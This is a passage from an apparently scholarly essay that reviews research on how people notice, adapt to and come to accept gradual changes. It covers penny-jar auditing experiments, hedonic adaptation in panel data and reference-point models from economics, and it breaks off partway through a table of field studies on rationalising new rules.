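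The slammed doors may be the more useful part of the analogy. Heinzmann's frogs stayed in the water only if nothing else happened for an hour and a half, and a noise unrelated to the temperature was enough to make them move. Political life is seldom that uneventful, and an election or a scandal may lead people to look again at a trend they had stopped noticing, even if the event has little to do with it.

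### Watching someone else's conduct get worse

Public correction usually involves a judgement about what is acceptable, but the examples of frogs and fading chimneys do not. Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, reported experiments that seemed to fill this gap. By analogy with change blindness, they predicted that people would overlook cheating that grew in small steps.

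In the first experiment, 76 people played the role of auditors. They saw pictures of jars of pennies, each with someone's estimate of how much money the jar held, and could either reject the estimate or sign a statement that it was within 10% of the truth. Approving an estimate paid 4% of its value, so higher estimates paid more. One in ten approvals was checked, with a $5 penalty if the estimate was off by more than 10%. Every jar held about $10. Half the participants saw accurate estimates for ten rounds, followed by a jump to $14. The other half saw estimates that rose by about 40 cents a round to $14.

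Over the last six rounds, when both groups judged identical estimates, the gradual group reportedly approved 52% of them and the abrupt group 24%. A second experiment tested whether the gradual group really believed the estimates. After similar rounds, participants valued the jars themselves and were paid for accuracy. Those who had seen a gradual rise gave an average value of $11.14, against $10.23 for the others. On these figures, misperception would explain only part of the effect, since people who thought a jar held about $11 had been approving estimates of $14.

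These numbers are no longer reliable evidence for the claim. Many Co-Authors is a website where Gino's collaborators report who collected and kept the data for their joint papers. According to its entry for this paper, Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four experiments, and Bazerman never had access to the raw data. In February 2025 Bazerman added that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative experiment, which did not confirm the original results. He said he had "lost faith in the paper's claims" and no longer stood by them.

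The website was set up after accusations about other work. Data Colada's *Clusterfake* opened a series of posts alleging fraud in the data of four other papers that Gino had co-written. Gino denies the allegations. Data Colada added that, to its knowledge, none of her co-authors helped to collect the data. The allegations do not show that anything was wrong with the penny-jar study, and the failed replication is a better reason to set its result aside. Bazerman's statement gives no sample size or estimate of the effect, so readers cannot tell from it whether people tolerate gradual wrongdoing a little more than sudden wrongdoing, or no more at all.

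*Why Financial Executives Do Bad Things* (Rose, Rose and colleagues, 2020) had meanwhile cited the finding as part of the evidence for a slippery slope in business, in which small misdeeds lead to large ones. The researchers then ran their own experiments and found little sign of one. Auditors read about a financial executive whose company might be misreporting its earnings, and some learned that the executive had already broken a minor rule. Learning this did not change how likely they thought fraud was. They thought fraud more likely when the chief financial officer was unkind to staff and aggressive about earnings targets.

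This is weak evidence against the penny-jar claim, because the auditors saw only one broken rule followed by a serious decision, rather than a decline in standards over a long series of reports. The result could even be worrying for a different reason, since an auditor might be expected to treat an earlier violation as a warning. Rose and colleagues do show that professional watchdogs can fail to respond to a pattern of conduct even when they can see all of it at once and don't have to remember anything.

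In their other experiment, 65 financial controllers and 69 students on executive business courses said whether they themselves would overstate earnings. Participants who had already broken a minor rule were no more likely to do so than those who had not if their boss was pleasant and relaxed about targets, and they were less likely to if the boss was harsh.

Research on bribery supports the same conclusion. *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (Köbis, van Prooijen and colleagues, 2017) reports four experiments in which participants were more likely to engage in severe corruption when they could do so straight away than when they had first engaged in minor forms. The payoffs were the same in both cases, so they could not explain the difference, and neither could participants' opinions of the acts. Köbis and colleagues suggest that people sometimes enter corruption abruptly, over a "steep cliff",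 rather than gradually.

However, their participants were deciding whether to do wrong, while the public in the thermostat model is deciding whether to object. The two could respond to the speed of change in opposite ways. An official may find it easier to take one large bribe than to work up to it, but colleagues would be more likely to report the large bribe than a series of growing favours. Since one of the penny-jar study's authors no longer stands by its results, the claim about colleagues is a reasonable guess that still needs an experiment.

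## Which good and bad changes people get used to

People who know that something has got worse may still stop minding it. Psychologists call this hedonic adaptation, in which the pleasure or distress that a change first brings fades over time. If adaptation were always quick and complete, the public could know about a harmful trend and feel no worse for it. Many psychologists believed adaptation came close to that until the early 2000s, when surveys that had followed the same people for years showed that it depends heavily on what has changed.

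### The treadmill and the set point

The theory started with the senses. In 1948 the psychologist Harry Helson proposed that people judge how heavy or bright something is against an adaptation level, a kind of average of what they have experienced before, which feels neutral to them. Somebody used to light parcels finds a ten-kilogram box heavy, but it feels light after a month of moving furniture.

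In 1971 Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell extended this to happiness. A pay rise is pleasant because it exceeds what a person is used to. Once the person gets used to the new salary, only another rise will bring the pleasure back. Brickman and Campbell called this the hedonic treadmill. Luhmann and Intelisano (2018) point out in *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being* that if people adapted to everything, no policy could make a population lastingly happier.

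According to set-point theory, people return to their own level of well-being, which is usually fairly cheerful rather than neutral. David Lykken and Auke Tellegen, who introduced the term in 1996, estimated from data on twins that genes explain 80% of the differences between people in the stable part of well-being. They suggested that trying to be happier might be "as futile as trying to be taller". But the 80% applies only to the stable part, and a later analysis that Luhmann and Intelisano cite attributes 52% of the differences in life satisfaction to stable influences, compared with 83% for personality.

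Shane Frederick and George Loewenstein wrote the treadmill as an equation in 1999. With P for a person's actual circumstances and B for the baseline, it is:

B this year = a × P last year + (1 − a) × B last year

The fraction a is the rate of adaptation. If a is 0.2, the baseline closes a fifth of the remaining gap each year, which corresponds to an adaptation time τ of about four and a half years.

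In Frederick and Loewenstein's account, how people feel depends on the gap between present conditions and their baseline, plus a constant for whatever is good or bad regardless of what came before. A long commute, for example, may be tiring even for someone who has never known a shorter one. A baseline that keeps pace with a slow trend therefore removes only the distress that comes from comparing the present with the past. Frederick and Loewenstein also allowed for people becoming less sensitive to gaps of any size, which would look much the same as a shifting baseline in a survey that asks only how people feel.

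### What 22 lottery winners could not show

The best-known evidence for the treadmill is a 1978 study in which Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman compared 22 lottery winners, 29 people paralyzed in accidents, and 22 people who had experienced neither. The winners were not significantly happier than the comparison group. The accident victims were less happy than both other groups, but their average rating was above the midpoint of the scale. Many psychologists took this as proof that people adapt to almost anything.

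In *Beyond the Hedonic Treadmill*, Diener, Lucas and Scollon (2006) calculated from the figures that the accident victims were 0.75 standard deviations less happy than the comparison group. If happiness follows a bell curve, the average victim was less happy than about 77% of that group. The victims were still happier than most people would guess, but that may only mean that those guesses are inaccurate.

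The result for the winners is weak because each group had only 22 people. A study of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is nearly 0.9 standard deviations or more, so the winners could have gained a good deal without the study detecting it.

The main problem is that each person answered only once, which larger groups would not have solved. Adaptation is a return toward an earlier level of happiness, which nobody had measured. In *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction*, Clark, Diener and colleagues (2008) raise the possibility that outgoing people do more of the things that cause spinal injuries. If so, the accident victims may have been happier than average before their injuries and lost more happiness than the comparison suggests.

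### Following the same people for years

The German Socio-Economic Panel allows a better test. Its interviewers have asked the same people every year since 1984 how satisfied they are with their lives, on a scale from 0 to 10. Clark and colleagues used over 130,000 answers from West Germans, covering the first twenty years, to follow people through six events.

For unemployment, Clark and colleagues compared a person's satisfaction in each successive year out of work with the same person's satisfaction at other times. If people adapt, the loss in satisfaction should shrink toward zero the longer they are out of work; otherwise, it should stay about the same. The researchers applied the same method to the years before each event to see when satisfaction began to change.

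| Event | Cases (men / women) | Years in advance that satisfaction changed (men / women) | Adaptation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 1,087 / 1,019 | 4 / 1 | Little for men, some for women after four years |
| Marriage | 1,076 / 1,031 | 3 / 1 | Full |
| Divorce | 327 / 352 | 4 / 2 | Full |
| Widowhood | 123 / 377 | 0 / 1 | Full |
| Birth of a child | 1,497 / 1,592 | 1 / 4 | Full |
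| Layoff | 935 / 669 | 2 / 1 | Full |

Widowhood brought the sharpest fall in life satisfaction of the six events, but satisfaction had mostly recovered after two years. Men who stayed unemployed were nearly as dissatisfied several years later as in the first year. Women who stayed unemployed appeared to recover, but this is uncertain because very few in the sample were unemployed for more than four years.

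"Full" adaptation here means that Clark and colleagues could no longer distinguish the remaining effect from zero, which is a weak test with only 123 widowers. Diener and colleagues, drawing on earlier analyses of the same panel, report that widowed people took about eight years to recover almost completely, and that divorce left a lasting loss. The choice of baseline can make a large difference. A researcher who uses the unhappy last year of a marriage will find that divorced people recover quickly.

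A return to the starting point also doesn't always mean that an effect has worn off. In a 2012 study that Luhmann and Intelisano describe, married people's satisfaction fell back to its level before the wedding, but the satisfaction of similar people who stayed single declined over the same years and ended up lower. Marriage seems to have had a lasting benefit that is visible only when married people are compared with a control group.

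Disability appears to be much harder to get used to. Richard Lucas used two national panels to follow people who became disabled. The larger panel covered an average of about seven years before the disability began and seven years after. Diener and colleagues report that satisfaction fell by a moderate to large amount and hardly recovered. People certified as 100% disabled were 1.20 standard deviations below their own earlier level. *Does Happiness Adapt* (Oswald and Powdthavee, 2007) gives a more optimistic estimate, in which adaptation makes up for 30% to 50% of the loss, depending on the severity of the disability, and at least half remains.

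Unemployment can lower people's life satisfaction even after they find work again. *Unemployment alters the set point for life satisfaction* (2004) used 15 years of data on more than 24,000 Germans. When people lost their jobs, their satisfaction dropped by about half a point. It then moved back toward its earlier level but, on average, did not fully recover, even after they had new jobs. People who had been unemployed before reacted just as badly to a new spell as people who had not.

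These figures are averages, and individuals vary widely. Diener and colleagues cite an analysis of the German panel in which 24% of people had moved significantly from their early level of satisfaction over 17 years, and 9% had moved by about two standard deviations or more.

*Subjective well-being and adaptation to life events* (Luhmann, Hofmann and colleagues, 2012) combined longitudinal data from 188 publications, with 65,911 participants, on four family events and four work events. It separated feelings, such as cheerfulness or anxiety, from people's considered judgement of how satisfied they are. Most events affected this judgement more strongly and consistently than they affected feelings. How desirable an event was supposed to be did not explain how much it affected people.

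### Poverty and lottery prizes

In *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data*, Clark, D'Ambrosio and Ghislandi (2014) examined 8,115 spells of poverty in the German panel between 1985 and 2012, counting people as poor if their household income, adjusted for household size, was below 60% of the national median. People were generally 0.2 to 0.3 points less satisfied than before they became poor, whether they had been poor for a few months or for more than five years.

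Women showed some recovery after five years, but it came from those who were at least 60 when they became poor, and some of them may have been getting over the death of a husband. Someone just below the poverty line was about 0.14 points less satisfied than when not poor, and someone with half that income was about 0.35 points less satisfied. Allowing for the depth of poverty did not change the pattern over time, so deepening poverty does not seem to have cancelled out the effect of people adapting. Leaving out the shorter spells of poverty, which the researchers tried in case the most resilient people had escaped early, did not change the pattern either.

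An earlier study of the same panel found that people adapt completely to income changes within four years. The two findings are compatible because falls into poverty are probably a small minority of income changes and tend to be severe. People entering poverty lost over 40% of their real income on average.

Money can have lasting effects in the other direction too. In 2016, Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini surveyed 3,334 Swedish lottery players, between five and 22 years after the draws. Just over 400 had won at least 1.5 million kronor (roughly $230,000 at the 2011 exchange rate), about eighteen times as many winners as in the 1978 study. Luck decided who won, so the winners should not have been happier people to begin with.

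Stockholm University's *A large lottery win makes us more content with life* reports that large-prize winners were more satisfied with their lives than other players, even more than a decade later. They were also slightly happier, but the difference was not statistically significant. The winners still had much of the money after ten years, so their circumstances were still better too. The extra satisfaction was mainly with their finances and did not extend to their health or friendships.

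### What speeds or slows adaptation

People can get used to bad changes and keep benefiting from good ones. They often recover from divorce within a few years, while Luhmann and Intelisano cite studies that found lasting gains after cosmetic surgery and moves to greener neighbourhoods.

Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert proposed in 2008 that an event affects people only while they pay attention to it, and that their attention fades once they have made sense of it. The effect should therefore last longer when an event is surprising, keeps changing or has an uncertain outcome. This would fit unemployment, where every rejected application is a reminder and people don't know when they will find work, and disability, which a person may be reminded of at every staircase. But the panel studies did not measure reminders or uncertainty, and Luhmann and Intelisano knew of no test of the whole theory.

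There is some direct evidence that constant pleasures fade and interruptions restore them. In a one-week experiment, people who gave up chocolate savoured it more afterwards than people who did not. Variety may have a similar effect, so someone who spends a pay rise only on restaurant dinners should get used to it sooner than someone who spends it on many different things.

Brickman and Campbell thought comparison with other people was especially powerful. A salary higher than last year's can still disappoint if colleagues earn more. That might explain why the benefit of a lottery prize lasts longer than that of a pay rise, since colleagues often get a rise at the same time but seldom win the lottery. Comparison could also keep poverty painful, although Clark and colleagues got practically the same results with a fixed poverty line, adjusted only for inflation, as with one defined relative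 to the current median.

Some studies found that people cope better if they feel in control of their lives, but another found a benefit for people who believe outside forces decide what happens to them. Luhmann and Intelisano warn that findings about which personalities adapt fastest often fail to replicate.

The conditions that ought to speed adaptation do not reliably predict which trends a public will come to accept. A gradual social trend meets some of them, because it brings few surprises and, if it affects everyone at a similar pace, nobody falls behind their neighbours. But poverty also brings few surprises by its fifth year, and most people in the German panel had not got used to it.

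### Conditions that last for decades

The panel studies cover events with known dates, because researchers need to compare people before and after. For changes that take decades, the main evidence comes from national averages. In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin observed that average happiness in a country could stay flat while incomes rose. Baselines may have risen along with incomes, or people may have been comparing themselves with neighbours who were also getting richer. Luhmann and Intelisano note that researchers have found this pattern mainly in countries with a stable recent history. In Russia and Greece, where economic and political conditions changed greatly, average well-being changed too.

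Differences between countries also suggest that people do not adapt completely. If they did, recent changes in a country's wealth would affect their well-being, but its level of wealth would not. In the research that Diener and colleagues review, national wealth strongly predicts well-being, while changes in wealth have inconsistent effects. Around the year 2000, average life satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 10 was 7.85 in Canada and 4.65 in Russia. Some of that gap could exist because Canadians choose high numbers more readily, but the difference in habits would have to be very large to explain all of it.

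### Whether the rating scale has moved

People may also change how they use the rating scale. Suppose a woman rates her life 7 before an illness, 5 soon after it and 6.5 three years later. She may feel better, or she may feel the same but have met people in a worse state and decided that her own condition deserves more than a 5. Clark and colleagues raise this objection in their work on poverty. If people gradually revise how they use the scale after a misfortune, their scores will recover whether or not they have adapted. Comparing each person's scores only with their own earlier ones does not solve this problem, because it removes permanent differences between people in how they use the scale, but not changes in how each person uses it over time.

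Researchers could test this by asking people to rate the same short descriptions of invented lives every year, along with their own lives. If the woman gives one of the invented lives a 5 soon after her illness and a 6 three years later, one point of her 1.5-point recovery may come from a change in how she uses the scale. Researchers could also use measures that do not depend on self-ratings, such as sleep records or the wording of social media posts.

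If people used the scale more generously, their scores would rise, so this cannot explain why scores stay low in poverty, disability and long unemployment. People in those situations may even feel worse than their answers suggest. The objection casts more doubt on the findings of full recovery from divorce and widowhood, though the meta-analysis offers some indirect reassurance. If people mostly lowered their standards while still feeling bad, events should affect their feelings for longer than their judgements of life as a whole. Luhmann and colleagues found that most events had a stronger effect on the judgements. But feelings are also self-rated, so people may have shifted that scale too.

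The economist Amartya Sen had a related worry about using satisfaction to measure how well people live. He wrote in 1990 that people in long-standing deprivation may accept it with "non-grumbling resignation" and limit their desires to what seems realistic. The German poor did not do this, at least in what they told interviewers, but they are a weak test of the argument because Sen had in mind people who cannot get adequate food or clothing.

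### Feeling, noticing and objecting

Life satisfaction measures how people feel about their lives, and someone can stop feeling bad about a condition but still notice it and object to it. A widower who is as satisfied as he was before his wife died has not forgotten her death, and presumably still wishes it had not happened. A woman who has got used to a wheelchair may be content with her life but still campaign for ramps because her preferred level, P*, has not changed.

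People can also stay quiet about conditions that still make them feel bad. Americans on Twitter stopped remarking on repeated cold weather even though it continued to worsen their mood. The deprived people Sen describes might know exactly how little they have, suffer from it, and ask for nothing.

Evidence that people have adapted to a condition therefore does not show whether their demand for change, R, has fallen. To find out, researchers would have to ask the same people every year how satisfied they are, what they think the condition's current level is, and what they want the government to do about it.

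## How reference points move after gains and losses

Economists have studied baselines mainly through people's choices, such as when they sell a share or how hard they look for work. They call a baseline a reference point, outcomes above it gains, and outcomes below it losses. This work matters for public correction because the public has to act on a gap between conditions and its baseline, and satisfaction scores are weak evidence of whether it will.

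Most research on how reference points move starts from prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. They argued that people care about changes from a reference point, usually whatever they have now, rather than about their total wealth, as standard theory assumes. A loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases, which economists call loss aversion, and each further dollar gained or lost matters a little less than the one before. In the 1992 version of the theory, a gain of x dollars has a value of x^0.88 and a loss of x dollars has a value of −2.25 × x^0.88. Winning $10 therefore adds about 7.6 units of value, and losing $10 takes away about 17.1.

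People's choices can depend on where their reference point lies. *Reference Point Adaptation* (Arkes, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2006) describes an investor who buys a share for $30 and sees it fall to $20. The share will then rise or fall by $5 with equal probability. If the reference point is still $30, both outcomes are losses, and the investor holds on because people tend to take risks when they are losing. If it has moved to $20, the same bet offers an equal gain or loss, and a loss-averse investor sells.

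On these figures, splitting a loss into smaller ones makes it feel worse. If people feel each loss in full before their reference point moves down, ten separate losses of $1 take away 22.5 points, about a third more than a single loss of $10. For the same reason, two $50 parking tickets can hurt more than one for $100. So prospect theory alone gives no reason to think that people will mind a slow decline less than a sudden one. They would mind it less only if the steps were too small to notice or were already expected.

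### Losses that people saw coming

Kahneman and Tversky said little about how reference points form. Kőszegi and Rabin (2006), in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, proposed that people compare what they get with what they recently expected to get. Someone who expected a salary of $60,000 and receives $50,000 feels a loss, even if the job makes them richer than before. Someone who misses a concert they had planned to attend feels worse than someone who never expected to go.

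In their formula, a person's overall utility has two parts:

u(c | r) = m(c) + μ(m(c) − m(r))

Here c is what the person gets and r is what they expected. The first part, m(c), is the ordinary benefit of having c, which Kőszegi and Rabin call consumption utility. The second part, the feeling of gain or loss, depends on the difference between the benefit received and the benefit expected. The function μ weights losses more than gains.

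Suppose an employee's pay falls from $60,000 to $50,000. Assume that each $1,000 provides one point of consumption utility and that each point of shortfall reduces gain–loss utility by two points.

| What the employee expected | Consumption utility | Gain–loss feeling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 for certain | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| An even chance of $50,000 or $60,000 | 50 | −10 | 40 |
| $60,000 for certain | 50 | −20 | 30 |

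In the middle row, the employee compares $50,000 with each of the two possible salaries and feels the average of the two comparisons. The pay cut lowers consumption by ten points in every row, but an employee who fully expected it feels no additional loss.

An announced or predictable trend may therefore hurt people without feeling like a loss. In the thermostat model, the baseline, B, is now the level people expect, so it can reach the new level before P does. An overnight cut can cause no feeling of loss if people have known about it for long enough, and a slow decline can cause a strong one if nobody foresaw it. In this account, slowness keeps people quiet only indirectly, because slow trends are often easier to predict. People who expected a pay rise can also feel a loss when their pay stays the same.

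A warning reduces the feeling of loss only if it comes early. In Kőszegi and Rabin's example, someone who has long expected $100 learns five minutes beforehand that it will not arrive. The person believes the news at once but still feels the loss five minutes later. The formula also leaves out distress at the announcement itself, so an early warning may make some of the pain come sooner rather than prevent it.

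People who no longer feel a loss can still want the old level back. Kőszegi and Rabin show that when people choose among certain outcomes, and follow the best plan they can expect themselves to carry out, they pick the outcome with the most consumption utility, just as they would without loss aversion. The employee who fully expected $50,000 still has the same preferred level, P*, and would take $60,000 if someone offered it.

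The result is less reassuring if people merely carry out whatever plan they have come to expect. Suppose a pair of shoes is worth $60 to a shopper, with the same weights on gains and losses as before. A shopper who expects to buy them will pay up to $90, because going home without them would feel like a loss. A shopper who expects not to buy them will pay no more than $40. At prices between $40 and $90, shoppers therefore do whatever they expected to do. Something similar could keep an unpopular arrangement going if giving it up felt like a loss, although voters, unlike shoppers, cannot decide alone.

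All this assumes that people correctly forecast both their circumstances and their own reactions. Kőszegi and Rabin acknowledge that this assumption is an extreme version of a realistic idea. A public that pays little attention to policy will often expect the wrong thing, so even a well-advertised change could surprise it.

### How far a reference point moves

Arkes and colleagues tried to measure the movement directly. They asked 138 finance students at Ohio State University to imagine that they had bought a share for $30 and had been delighted, a month later, to find it trading at $36. The students then said what price this month would make them just as happy. A student whose reference point was still $30 would answer $36, while one whose reference point had moved all the way to $36 would answer $42. The average answer was $40.24, which implies that the reference point had risen by $4.24,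 or 71% of the gain.

Another 141 students imagined a fall from $30 to $24 and named the price that would make them just as sad again. Their average answer was $21.49, so their reference point had fallen by only $2.51, or 42% of the loss. The students apparently adapted faster to gains than to losses.

The same difference appeared in several variations:

| Task | Students (gain / loss) | Movement after a $6 gain | Movement after a $6 loss |
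|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined share | 138 / 141 | $4.24 | $2.51 |
| Imagined share, sold and then bought back | 66 / 60 | $5.84 | $3.07 |
| One of two imagined shares, one up and one down | 22 / 25 | $3.82 | $1.55 |
| Share with a price set by coin flips | 41 / 40 | $6.38 | $5.49 |
| Share traded for real money | 100 in total | $5.93 | $5.34 |

In the real-money task, students held a share that had gone from $20 to either $26 or $14 and would next rise or fall by $4. They named the lowest price they would accept for it, and the researchers inferred their reference point from that price. The students had a reason to answer carefully because a good answer could earn them more money.

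With money at stake, the difference shrank from $1.73 to $0.59. It was still statistically significant, but the students had adapted to nearly all of the gain or loss within one session. The dollar amounts depend on an assumption about the shape of the value function. Arkes and colleagues used an exponent of 0.2 instead of the usual 0.88, because some answers fit no reference point at 0.88. They report that an exponent of 0.5 gave an even stronger asymmetry.

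The difference in the first task may be larger partly because some students thought in percentages. A rise from $30 to $36 is a gain of 20%, and they may have looked for another 20% gain instead of another $6. If all the students did this, their answers would imply that the reference point rose by $3.53 and fell by $3.14, and most of the asymmetry would disappear. Participants in the real-money task gave a selling price, which avoids this problem, so the smaller estimate from that task is probably more reliable.

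Arkes and colleagues suggest that people move their reference points in ways that make them feel better. After a gain, people who raise their reference point keep the pleasure they have already had and can enjoy the next gain as a new one. After a loss, if they leave it where it was, a further loss adds to the old one and hurts less than it would alone. But the researchers calculate that someone who cared only about feeling good would move the reference point by $2 after the gain and not at all after the loss. The students moved theirs much further in both directions, so accepting the facts seems to have mattered more than feeling good.

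Attention may also contribute. In a 2005 study that Arkes and colleagues discuss, Karlsson, Loewenstein and Seppi found that investors look at their portfolios more often when the market is rising. People who avoid bad news have less opportunity to get used to it. Avoidance cannot explain the experiments, where the students learned about the losses as plainly as the gains, but it could matter for a trend people would rather not think about.

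### The first price and the last

People might compare the present with any earlier point in a trend. Baucells, Weber and Welfens (2007), in *Reference Point Formation Over Time*, showed 55 students in Mannheim 63 charts of a share price, each with three to ten prices. The students imagined that they had bought the share at the first price and then gone on holiday, where they could watch the price but not trade. They clicked on the selling price that would leave them neither happy nor unhappy. A pilot had asked for the price that was neither a gain nor a loss, but students took that as a question about accounting and nearly always gave the purchase price.

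The starting price had a large effect on the students' neutral price. In one pair of charts, the share ended at €200 and had the same high, low and average, but it started at €250 in one and €150 in the other. The average neutral price was €235 for the first and €182 for the second. Across all the charts, the first price carried about 50% of the weight, the last about 30%, and the prices in between about 20% combined. An earlier experiment by Uri Gneezy had suggested that people use the highest past price as their reference point, but here the peak had little influence once the other prices were taken into account.

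The charts also gave some support to Arkes and colleagues. When the price stayed at €200, the average neutral price was €202. A temporary rise to €250 increased that average by about €6, and a temporary fall to €150 lowered it by about €4. The students varied a great deal, though, with sixteen relying mainly on the purchase price, eight on the current price, and thirty on a mixture that included the average.

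The published version, *Reference-Point Formation and Updating* (2011), adds that the weights on the intermediate prices do not decay with time, and concludes that reference prices are "not recursive". Under a recursive rule, like Frederick and Loewenstein's for the hedonic treadmill, the starting point loses a little more weight every year, which did not happen in the students' answers.

The difference matters a great deal for slow change. Suppose the invented policy rises from 40 to 60, this time in equal steps. If people give half the weight to the start, 30% to the present and 20% to the average of the years between, B ends at 48, 12 points below P, whether the climb took five years or fifty. If B instead follows P with an adaptation time of five years, the gap is about 5 points after a twenty-year climb and only 2 after a fifty-year one. Slowness therefore helps the trend escape correction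 only if people stop giving weight to where it started.

Participants in this experiment could not forget the first price, because it was on the screen, and it was also a price they had supposedly paid. Rising income inequality has no purchase date. The nearest equivalent may be the level when a person first took an interest, as it was for Pauly's fisheries researchers. If people do keep that first level as their reference point, they could object to a trend all their lives without passing the objection on to their children.

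### Job seekers, taxi drivers and vending machines

Studies of real decisions seem to give more support to the idea that older conditions gradually stop affecting people's reference points. In DellaVigna, Lindner and colleagues' *Reference-Dependent Job Search* (2016), newly unemployed people search hard for work because their income is below their reference point. As they get used to the lower income, they search less. They search harder again as a cut in benefits approaches, then ease off once they are used to the new amount.

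DellaVigna and colleagues compared this model with the rates at which unemployed Hungarians left unemployment. It fitted the data substantially better than most versions of the standard model, which has no reference point, and better than a model based on habit formation. A Japanese summary, *参照点依存ジョブ・サーチ* (2018), explains that the reference point is a person's average income over a fixed number of recent periods. If income drops once and then stays constant, the reference point falls halfway to the new income by the middle of that number of periods and reaches it by the end, however high the earlier income was. The researchers estimate that this adjustment is slow.

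If the model is right, getting used to a lower income makes people try less hard to restore it. They may still be discontented, as the long-term unemployed men in the German panel were. But people might also search less because they have run out of promising vacancies. DellaVigna, Heining and colleagues asked 6,349 Germans on unemployment benefit, twice a week for four months, how hard they were looking for work (*Evidence on Job Search Models from a Survey of Unemployed Workers*). Effort was flat at first, rose until benefits ran out, and then declined. A moving reference point can explain this pattern, but so can a change in how difficult people find searching as their time out of work grows.

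Taxi drivers appear to adjust their income targets within a single shift. Economists have long argued about whether drivers aim for a daily income and go home once they reach it. On Kőszegi and Rabin's account, a driver who expects a good day sets a higher target, so only unexpected earnings should lead to an early finish. *Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points* (Thakral and Tô, 2021) found that drivers were more likely to stop after earning more, and that recent earnings had a stronger effect than earlier earnings. Thakral and Tô conclude that the target adjusts to unexpected income after a delay, so by evening a driver counts a morning windfall as part of the day's plan but still sees one in the last hour as a bonus.

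Tiredness might produce a similar pattern. Drivers who keep working after a poor start may be the ones with the most energy left, and so the least likely to stop later. Higher earnings would then be associated with earlier finishes even if no driver had a target, and recent earnings could appear to matter most. An experiment avoids this kind of selection. Xu (2026), in *Reference-Dependent Pricing*, randomly set different prices on more than 800 vending machines for three to six months, then gave them all the same discounted prices. Visits dipped immediately after a price increase and later recovered. The recovery shows that customers came back, but they may still have thought the snacks overpriced.

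Adaptation times in these studies differ too widely to give a single figure for politics. Taxi drivers seem to adjust over hours, vending machine customers over weeks or months, and Americans' sense of normal weather over several years. The pace probably depends on how often people encounter what they are judging, and most people buy snacks far more often than they think about the distribution of income.

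### Whether people really compare with their expectations

Kőszegi and Rabin's proposal remains disputed. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Spinu (2017) describe the evidence on how reference points form as scarce and mixed. They list an experiment by Abeler and colleagues (2011) among several results that fit the proposal, and the share-price experiments of Baucells and colleagues among those that do not. They also warn that other rules may explain the supporting results equally well.

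People usually expect to keep what they have, which makes it hard to tell whether their reference point is the status quo or their expectations. In a standard experiment, researchers give an object to some participants at random, and the owners then value it more highly than the others do. Economists had taken this as evidence that the reference point is the status quo. Kőszegi and Rabin reply that the owners presumably expected to keep the object, so the result also fits their theory that expectations set the reference point. They cite a study of sports card traders in which experienced collectors showed much less of the effect than inexperienced ones. Experienced collectors expect to part with their cards, so they should not feel a trade as a loss. They may also differ in other ways, such as knowing what a card is worth.

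The share-price charts look like a cleaner test. The students assumed that tomorrow's price was as likely to be above today's as below it, so today's price was the best forecast. Yet they gave more weight to the purchase price. Someone who thinks expectations set the reference point could answer that the purchase price was the best forecast on the day of purchase, and that people judge the outcome by what they expected then. This fits the theory, which uses the beliefs a person held when they first focused on a decision. But Kőszegi and Rabin admit that choosing this moment takes judgement. That makes the theory hard to refute, because either the purchase price or the latest price could count as the reference point.

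How people react to slow change depends almost entirely on when they formed the expectations they judge it against. People who revise their expectations every January will find each year's small step unremarkable, but those who keep the expectations they had at twenty may be angry at forty, because the small steps have added up to something they never foresaw.

### When a trend brings both benefits and harms

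If people adapt to gains faster than to losses, they may come to dislike a trend that brings both, even if they welcomed it at first. Suppose a trend brings a benefit worth 18 points and a harm worth 6, and losses weigh 2.25 times as much as gains. People welcome the trend at first because the benefit outweighs the harm by 18 to 13.5. Now suppose they adapt to 71% of the benefit and 42% of the harm, as the students did with the imagined share. The benefit now feels like about 5 points and the harm like about 8, so people resent the trend even though it has not changed. Lim, in *Reference Point Adaptation and Mental Accounting*, draws a related conclusion about investors, who find later gains less impressive once they are used to the first ones.

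This would help public correction, because objections would grow with time. But the effect might be small. If people adapt at the rates found in the real-money results, they adapt to 99% of the benefit and 89% of the harm, which leaves 0.2 points of felt benefit and 1.5 of felt harm. The harm still outweighs the benefit, but both may be too faint to make anyone complain. Even people who resent the trend might not demand its reversal. In Kőszegi and Rabin's formula, they still get 12 points more consumption utility than they would without the trend, and once they take the benefit for granted, giving it up would count as a loss.

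None of these experiments followed a change that brought both benefits and harms over several years. Arkes and colleagues studied a single jump in one price, within an experimental session or over an imagined couple of months. In real trends, the benefit and the harm may differ in kind, such as more convenience and less privacy, or fall on different people. Life events do not show a consistent asymmetry between adapting to gains and adapting to losses. People largely recovered from the death of a spouse, while winners of large lottery prizes stayed more satisfied for years.

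## When people come to prefer what is already in place

People who opposed a policy sometimes come to want it once they have it. They remember how things used to be but would no longer choose to go back. In the thermostat model, their preferred level, P*, has moved toward the actual level, P, so their demand for change shrinks. Someone who has only got used to a policy, by contrast, may still want to be rid of it.

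Researchers have several explanations for this preference. Status quo bias, which the economists William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser named in 1988, is a tendency to favour the present arrangement because it is the present one. System justification, a term associated with the psychologist John Jost, is a motive to see one's own society, including its faults, in a good light. Rationalisation is a more specific response in which people find reasons to like an outcome they cannot escape.

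People may also try a policy and find that it works. That would be learning, and few would call it a failure of public correction.

### Approval that rises when a rule takes effect

How people react to a restriction seems to depend on whether they think it is certain. In two studies reported in *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (2012), people who learned that a restriction on their freedom was sure to come into effect viewed it more favourably than a control group did, and valued that freedom less. When the same restriction was not certain, people viewed it less favourably than the control group did and valued the freedom more.

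Kristin Laurin, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, later looked for the same reaction to real events. Laurin's 2018 paper reports three field studies:

| Event | Who answered | What Laurin measured | Result once it took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco's ban on selling plastic water bottles | 29 residents before and 50 others after | Attitude to the ban | More favourable |
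| Ontario's ban on smoking in parks and on restaurant patios | 248 smokers, surveyed twice | How much of their smoking they had done in those places | Smokers reported less than they had in the first survey |
| Donald Trump's inauguration | 621 Americans, surveyed twice before and once after | Attitude to the Trump presidency, and how real it felt | More favourable |

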